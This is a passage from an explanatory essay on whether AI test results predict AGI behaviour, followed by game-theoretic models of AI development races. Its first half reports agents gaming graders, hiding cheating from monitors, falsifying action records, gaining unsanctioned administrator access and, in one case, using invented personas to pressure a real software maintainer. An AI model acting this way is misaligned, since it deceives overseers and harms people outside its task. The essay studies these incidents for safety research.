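Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will ever fully reconcile them with people who expect superintelligence, but they have made predictions that could prove wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that elections depend heavily on chance and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Existing experiments hardly test this, because participants are asked to do no more than something like give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they have not settled how large an AI's advantage would have to be to count as meaningful.

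Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would also count against this view. If hospitals or courts handed important decisions to new models within months, regulators might be too late to prevent a race, so its proponents suggest tracking the speed of adoption. A serious loss of control with no smaller failures before it would contradict the continuity hypothesis.

The exception they state most openly is recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in Seoul that their framework is correct "unless and until" something like it breaks the continuity with the past. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner (2026) recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change name the milestone that would cause it, such as fully automated AI research. Narayanan predicts that progress would not jump even if AI could do every separate task in most intellectual jobs. AI research may be the first field where this prediction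 is tested, but a few companies will hold most of the evidence and can choose whether to publish it.

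## Does good behaviour in tests predict good behaviour in an AGI?

Testers can show that a model is able to do something, such as solve a difficult equation, by watching it succeed. Showing that a model will not do something is much harder. A model that comes across a password during a test and leaves it alone may be honest, but it may also have had no use for the password or suspected that somebody was watching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calls testing for misbehaviour "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing for ability.

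Anyone who plans to build an AGI, whether slowly or ahead of a rival, has to rely on tests of its behaviour at some point. The case for a halt depends largely on the claim that these tests will mislead people when it matters most.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a company gives a model 3,000 chances to misbehave and it takes none of them. If *p* is the chance of failure in each trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. With 3,000 clean trials, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

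A failure rate of one in 1,000 might be good enough for one employee, but a widely used model could take ten million actions a day, which would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 trials without a failure cannot establish that. To bring the upper limit down to one failure a day, the company would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the situations the model will face in use, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

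Failure rates can vary enormously from one situation to another. After several Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in each session). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of about one per 120 million transcripts. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. But when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 an unusually hard hacking challenge in July 2026, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (about 21 per cent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

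An AGI would face more unfamiliar situations than any earlier system, because people would give it work that no earlier system could do. Testers can add hard cases as they think of them, but they cannot safely give the AGI a real opportunity to take control. The first-attempt argument starts from this limit on testing.

### When a model suspects a test

Test awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that somebody is testing it. Suppose the model in the example recognises nine in ten of its 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the limit on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100, or 100,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit, because a model that misbehaves at every real opportunity could also pass all 3,000. The company usually doesn't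 know which trials the model recognised.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, published the best-known experiment on this problem, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, defined as deliberately hiding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The models learned a short set of principles against deception and practised reasoning about them before acting. The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, with more than 180 settings. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent of cases to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

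The researchers could not rule out that test awareness accounted for part of the thirtyfold improvement on unfamiliar tasks. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models acted covertly less often when they thought about being tested than when they did not.

Models also seem to be growing more aware that they are being tested. Anthropic now looks for this awareness using interpretability tools, which read some of a model's internal activity. Another model then scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the tested model treated the situation as a test and made some concrete choice because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored this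 high, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks somebody is testing it. If training achieved that, test awareness would be harmless. In a post, cheema complains that Anthropic has published how often this awareness affects a choice, but little on whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without those figures, nobody can correct the test results for test awareness.

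A model that suspects it is in a test can also behave worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A model that has spent much of its training in simulations has some reason to assume that anyone it harms is simulated too.

### What graders reward

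Training can produce good test results without producing good behaviour. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, and a grader can score only what it can see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues. A monitor read the reasoning of AI agents during programming tasks and was good at spotting cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training score, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but stopped writing that they intended to.

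Developers who looked only at the monitor's reports would have thought they had solved the problem. One remedy is to leave the model's reasoning out of the score, so that the model has no incentive to disguise it, but this may not be enough. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which models learned to conceal their cheating when penalties applied only to their final actions. The concealment carried over to tasks they had not seen in training.

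This behaviour is called reward hacking, and it does not require a long-term plan. A model that aims only for a high score on the current task has an incentive to cheat whenever cheating is easier than doing the work, and to hide the cheating whenever the grader would object. The incentive to cheat is strongest when the task is impossible, because honest work is then certain to fail.

### When many copies share a flaw

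A company that runs 1,000 copies of one model has less protection against dishonesty than a company with 1,000 employees. When one employee is dishonest, most of the others will not join in and somebody may report it, but whatever leads one copy of a model to misbehave is likely to affect the other copies in the same way.

Vaid tested how cheating spreads in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty automatic check that rejected correct code. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the agent's instructions forbade, but the agent could report the fault instead. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 per cent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

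Once one agent in a team of 16 had cheated successfully and the others had seen it, about 14 of the other 15 would cheat too. A tester who knew only how often the model cheated when tested alone would expect about one cheat from the whole team, and another 10,000 tests of the model alone would not have revealed the copying.

A single added sentence was sometimes enough to make an agent cheat for the first time. When Vaid told agents with an empty record that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

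Catching attempts to cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 attempts, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these attempts in the record still cheated. The rejected work still showed them how to cheat. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and two did after a second warning.

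Vaid's results come from a single kind of programming task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also didn't always last. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, so not every model has this weakness. But Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. So a company's reputation is a poor guide to how its next model will behave in a group.

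### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had behaved much like Vaid's, but on a larger scale and against a real target. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an unreleased research model. In a separate summary,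 Greenblatt (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had a way to produce a correct answer to any of their tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. In describing OpenAI's first account, the technology news site The Decoder had given the more obvious explanation that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

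The attack was reward hacking rather than a bid for power. Even so, the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack's busiest period quickly took part.

Many also tried to falsify the record of their actions. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in doing this, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some false entries. The trials were small, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to deceive the grader rather than people. The investigators could learn the agents' motives because the agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. Those motives are reassuring, but a successful forgery would still have misled any person who relied on the record.

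The agents also worked faster than people could have followed. At ten seconds a message, one person would need nearly five working weeks to read everything they sent in those five days. The investigators had AI models read most of the transcripts. These models included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack. One of the AI models reading the transcripts described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive, though the investigators saw no sign that it had done so on purpose.

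Agents also gained "full administrator access to a research cluster" within OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, according to a company report quoted in the newsletter Platformer. The outside investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it did not establish what the agents did with that access. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model.

### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its tests had targeted real people. It had set seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The models had internet access, and some of their developers' safety filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

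In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source program. It then invented several people to pressure the program's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI found that no harm resulted, but judged that some of the attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would have stopped them.

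Mythos 5 was trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to complete without going beyond the task, but the model also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for a model with alignment training.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as simulated. If it sincerely believed that, it was more like the taxi driver who gets lost than the one who cheats, and better information should have stopped it. AISI researchers tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They took the model's working notes from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the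 maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it whether an attack would cause harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, how closely their answers matched their actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

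The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all of which led to the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. It makes monitoring harder because anyone reading the model's reasoning finds an apparently innocent explanation for the attack.

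Mythos 5 may have carried out some of the attacks because it suspected, correctly, that the replays were simulations. But that does not explain why, when asked directly, it said that a real person would be harmed. Mythos 5 would have scored much better on a test made up of questions than its conduct deserved.

Newer Claude models did better, and Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because Opus 5.5 more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Opus 5.5 also did not misbehave in Vaid's experiments, which involved a different kind of temptation. That is some evidence for better training, but the model may have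 recognised those experiments as tests too.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues then left Astra out of their replays because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. A model may attack more freely than it would in real use if it thinks its victims are imaginary, or behave better if it thinks its honesty is being tested. A raw failure rate can therefore overstate or understate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

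Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated. That seems right, because the description could be wrong in real use, as it was with Mythos 5.

### What employees say about unreleased models

The public results mostly concern models available to customers, which do not include the strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources told Mills that these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

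The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version to satisfy whoever is monitoring them. If so, these models conceal much more than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which recorded their intentions fairly openly. Monitoring would then be least reliable for the most advanced models, where it is needed most.

Anonymous accounts are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. The most worried employees may be the most willing to talk, and the article gives no failure rates or descriptions of the tests. But these employees have seen models that outsiders cannot examine, and Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, has raised similar concerns under his own name. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". In his experience, the most senior employees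 were the most concerned.

Some employees suggested keeping the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since most of the agents were copies of a model OpenAI had never released. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies have begun to hold back models after testing them, so poor test results influence what they release. A model that hides its reasoning and gets good results is a harder problem, because nobody has a reason to hold it back.

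### Warnings, or signs that control already lags

People who expect to learn control step by step can find much support in the events of 2026. The failures came to light while the damage was still limited. The agents explained much of what they were doing, and investigators traced the failures partly to problems developers can fix, such as impossible tasks and careless internet access. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it now requires a reason for giving a model internet access. The newer Claude models also behaved better, whatever the reason.

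The time taken to detect and respond to these incidents is less encouraging. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, and the institute noticed on 28 July through general security monitoring, not through monitoring built for the test. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August, after an earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were communicating in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI either missed the first signs or failed to act on them effectively.

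The warnings that optimists predicted did arrive, but the developers were slow to use them, which is a serious problem for learning step by step. Most of the fixes so far have been to the models' surroundings, such as tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring. These make it harder for a model to do harm, but they are not evidence that the next model will have better aims.

On present evidence, good behaviour in tests is a fair guide to how a model will behave in similar tasks that it cannot easily tell apart from the tests, but a poor guide to what a more capable model would do with new opportunities. Bad behaviour in tests is more informative because it proves that the model will misbehave in at least one kind of situation, even if nobody knows how common that situation is.

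To test whether control is catching up, researchers could suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness and repeat the tests. If Opus 5.5 still refused to attack, that would suggest that better training explains its good results. If it began to attack as often as earlier models, those results would have come mostly from recognising that it was being tested. The tools for reading and altering a model's internal activity are imperfect, so several methods would have to give the same result.

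Before testing each new model, developers could also write down which failures they expect and how often. If these predictions proved accurate for several generations of models, including on unfamiliar tasks, people would have some reason to trust a prediction about an AGI. Repeated surprises would mean developers were finding faults without understanding what caused them.

A company with few known incidents may be bad at finding them, so its monitoring also needs testing. One way is to plant fake incidents in the records and count how many the monitors catch. If they caught 80 of 100 planted incidents and had found four real ones, the real total would probably be about five. If they caught only 10 of the planted incidents, it would probably be about 40. These estimates might be too low, because real incidents could be better hidden than planted ones. It would be a good sign if the catch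 rate kept rising and the delay before discovery kept shrinking as the models became more capable.

Above all, researchers need to find out where models' motives come from. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and trace the worst ones to training conditions. A developer could then retrain a model without the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour disappeared. For the attack on Hugging Face, this would have to start with the research model behind most of the activity. The outside investigators could not question that model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers had no access to it either.

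## Does adding rivals make the outcome worse?

A developer that finds a worrying fault in its AI system has to decide how long to spend on it, and the decision depends partly on who else is close to finishing. Most people who worry about a race expect competition to shorten that time. Economists and philosophers have tested this idea with mathematical models. The models show which assumptions must be true for an extra rival to make the outcome worse, though they can't predict what any real company will do.

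### *Racing to the precipice*

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues first circulated in 2013, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

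Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*.

1. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets 1 − *e* when the AI works and nothing when it doesn't, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
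2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its payoff is then about *s* − *d*.
3. The follower prefers to race if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* being greater than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead, the chance falls to 60 per cent at an enmity of 0.5 and to zero at 0.2. The leader takes risks only because a more careful leader would lose to a follower taking even bigger ones. With an enmity of 1, that follower would take no precautions.

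Enmity between governments may be high. Rendall and colleagues think a race could push officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

More teams usually make the race closer. If capabilities are spread evenly over a range of width *μ*, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table gives this chance, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, when enmity is 1 and *μ* is 2, so the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

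| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how far along they and their rivals are. A team without this information chooses its precautions for an average race, but a leader that knows a rival is close behind will take fewer precautions. The AI companies are probably closest to the bottom row, since they publish test scores and hire one another's staff, though they hide much about their unreleased models.

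When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, but only if skill matters far more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

The model depends on the assumption that safety precautions slow a team down. If they didn't, every team would choose complete safety and the number of teams would not matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think roughly this happened with self-driving cars, where the cautious company won. But the model also leaves out one danger of having many rivals. Its race ends with the first AI, while in reality the losers may finish their own systems, and each of those could fail too.

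People in a laboratory game seem to respond to competition much as the model's teams do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Unsafe choices were driven mainly by falling behind, rather than by the level of risk or players' own taste for risk. A game is weak evidence about how a large company would behave, but it suggests that the developer in second place deserves at least as much attention as the leader.

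The number of rivals may also have a natural limit. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model a contest in which every competitor pays for its research whether or not it wins. Teams that expect to lose stay out, so Naudé and Dimitri predicted that there would never be many serious competitors. Their prediction has held up well. The 72 projects of 2020 have given way to a handful of contenders, though even a handful may be too many.

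### When each company counts only part of the danger

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

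The critical number also affects whether governments should restrict computing power. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI closer. They can also reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each can put more into safety work, but they increase it when there are many. Limiting every company's chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry with only two or three competitors.

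These results assume a fixed pool of resources, so each new company leaves less for the others. That assumption is questionable for AI, where a new competitor often brings new investors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead gives every company its own computers. In its model, extra rivals still make each company race harder, because the company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates and has more competitors from whom it can take the prize.

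Gan expresses this as a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. For *N* racing companies the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for future profits, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. If all the companies follow a common rule, nobody gains a head start and the hurdle is just *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 7.5 per cent and *π* at one half. Three racing companies then have a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times as high as under the common rule.

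The next table covers the period from when an AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until one surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
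| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing companies is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the strength of the contest until three companies would choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows follow from that assumption, and they are useful for comparison but not as forecasts. Danger increases most when the number of racing companies goes from two to three.

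Much of the increase depends on early companies having a better chance of winning the prize. Without that advantage, three separate companies would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. The result also depends on safety knowledge building up month by month, as it does in Gan's model. If it did not, slowing down would only lengthen exposure to dangerous systems, and even companies under a common rule would have no reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary safety research produces knowledge that would still hold for a superintelligence. If they are right, a slower race reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than the table indicates.

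The table is based on the assumption that a given pace of research is equally dangerous however many companies share it. Gan also tries assuming that each company adds its own fixed amount of danger. The companies may then slow down as others join, but the total danger still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

If a rule raised the share of its computing power that each company uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. This is a smaller drop than one might expect, because the companies would use part of the extra safety to go faster, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research.

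The models differ on whether one company can slow the race by itself. UChicago News reports that in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, rivals should slow down too if a company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

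According to Gan, when one of *N* equal companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too if the winner's prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what every surviving company gets anyway. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two companies the condition is always met, because the threshold is zero. With three, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and with five, more than 15 times. An extra rival therefore also makes it less likely that anyone will follow a company that slows down, which matters to the dispute between supporters of a halt over whether one company should pause alone.

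### Racing at a loss

In Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the worst possible outcome does not discourage the race, however bad it is. For example, suppose two rivals could each deploy an AGI now. A rival gives up 10 to deploy. The chance of success is 80 per cent, and success is worth 20 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and each side loses 100.

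The side that deploys expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. The side that lets the other deploy expects −20, because it faces the same risk of disaster and wins nothing. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, but going first is the smaller loss. If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the figures would be −194 and −200. Going first would still be better by 6, because the expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever side deploys.

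In this example, a developer with no rival would wait to deploy until success was worth 37.5, but one with a rival would deploy at 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse. A third or fourth rival changes little, because the harm from the disaster cancels out between any two developers. In this model, almost all the harm from competition comes from going from one developer to two.

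The result depends on Tan's assumption that if a developer waits, its rival will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival instead deploys with probability *r*, and otherwise nobody does, the expected loss from waiting is 20 × *r*, so waiting is better than deploying whenever *r* is below 70 per cent. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000, waiting is better whenever *r* is below 97 per cent. Under this assumption, a worse disaster is a much stronger reason to wait, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

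Tan's defence is that the race has already started, so each side should expect the other to keep going. This claim about the rivals doesn't come from the mathematics. Tan mentions a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can last if the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of being first.

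Sharing the prize would also weaken the incentive. In the example, if a binding agreement gave the loser 40 per cent of the winnings, neither side would deploy until doing so was worthwhile for the two of them together. Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. A smaller deposit would still help, but to remove the incentive entirely, the deposit would have to be twice each side's loss from the disaster, and Tan admits that nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe.

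In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop developing for good and keep the profits from what it has already built, an option that Tan leaves out. The danger ends when both have stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if everyone else paused too. In the model, firms with that preference do stop, provided that each sees at once when the other has stopped. Before stopping, they develop at least as far as a single firm would, but there is a limit to how much further competition can push them.

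If each firm learns of the other's decision late, both try to be the second to stop. When the delay is long enough, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Both firms also race until disaster comes if each thinks its rival is quite likely never to stop under any circumstances. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also lead a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

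Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it can end one. The results differ because the rivals learn different things. A developer that sees from a competitor's latest published scores that it is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. If an inspector can confirm that the competitor has paused, the developer has a reason to stop too.

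### The unilateralist's curse

The developers discussed so far competed because they wanted the prize, but extra decision-makers can also cause trouble when all of them care only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If they all act on their own estimates, the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

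Suppose building an AGI now would be harmful, with a true value of −1, and developers' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Even a developer who is neither reckless nor greedy then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. With four independent developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent (1 − 0.84⁴), and with ten it is 82 per cent.

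The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He decided to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project.

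A developer who believes that its own precautions are better than anyone else's has a further reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a company thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival only 70 per cent, going first is worth an extra 10 to it when a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and an extra 100 when the loss would be 1,000. The company therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it expects a disaster to be. Every company can believe that it is the safest, but they can't all be right. This is a difficulty for Anthropic's bet that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier, though it does not prove that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals.

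Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of the group can lift the curse by sharing their evidence, demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or accepting a collective decision. In their model, if five developers with the errors described above took a majority vote, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall from 58 per cent to about 3 per cent. Scientists did something similar in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on combining DNA from different organisms. They held to this until a conference in 1975 agreed on guidelines.

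The reverse problem arises when every member has a veto. The most pessimistic member can block something that would benefit everybody, as can happen in the UN Security Council. A treaty that needed every AI power's signature would face the same problem.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. It argues that people already face so much pressure to conform that a principle of conformity would mostly hold back good ideas. One reader replied that acting alone may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because some new technologies could do irreversible harm.

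Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse matters most where society has no checks to catch a mistake. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because many later tests exist to catch a dangerous drug. Such checks tend to be missing for new technologies, poorly regulated fields and rare but extreme disasters, and Armstrong thought that future AI would belong to all three groups. Governments have since introduced some checks, but in most places a company can still begin training a more capable model without anyone else's permission.

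The calculation overstates the danger an extra company adds because it assumes that developers make errors independently, even though they read the same research and hire from the same small group of people. But shared errors would also make a vote less reliable, since a majority could be wrong for the same reason.

### Whether one joint project would be safer

Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of rival teams was to encourage them to merge. A single project could share its safety research with everyone working on the problem, and it could spend six months on a fault without being overtaken by a rival. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and money from safety research and to make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it.

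Many proposals are modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries founded in 1954 to share equipment none of them could easily afford alone. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to build the most advanced AI. CERN is an imperfect model because it does no military work and publishes its results, whereas an AGI project would have military value to every member and would have to keep its models secret.

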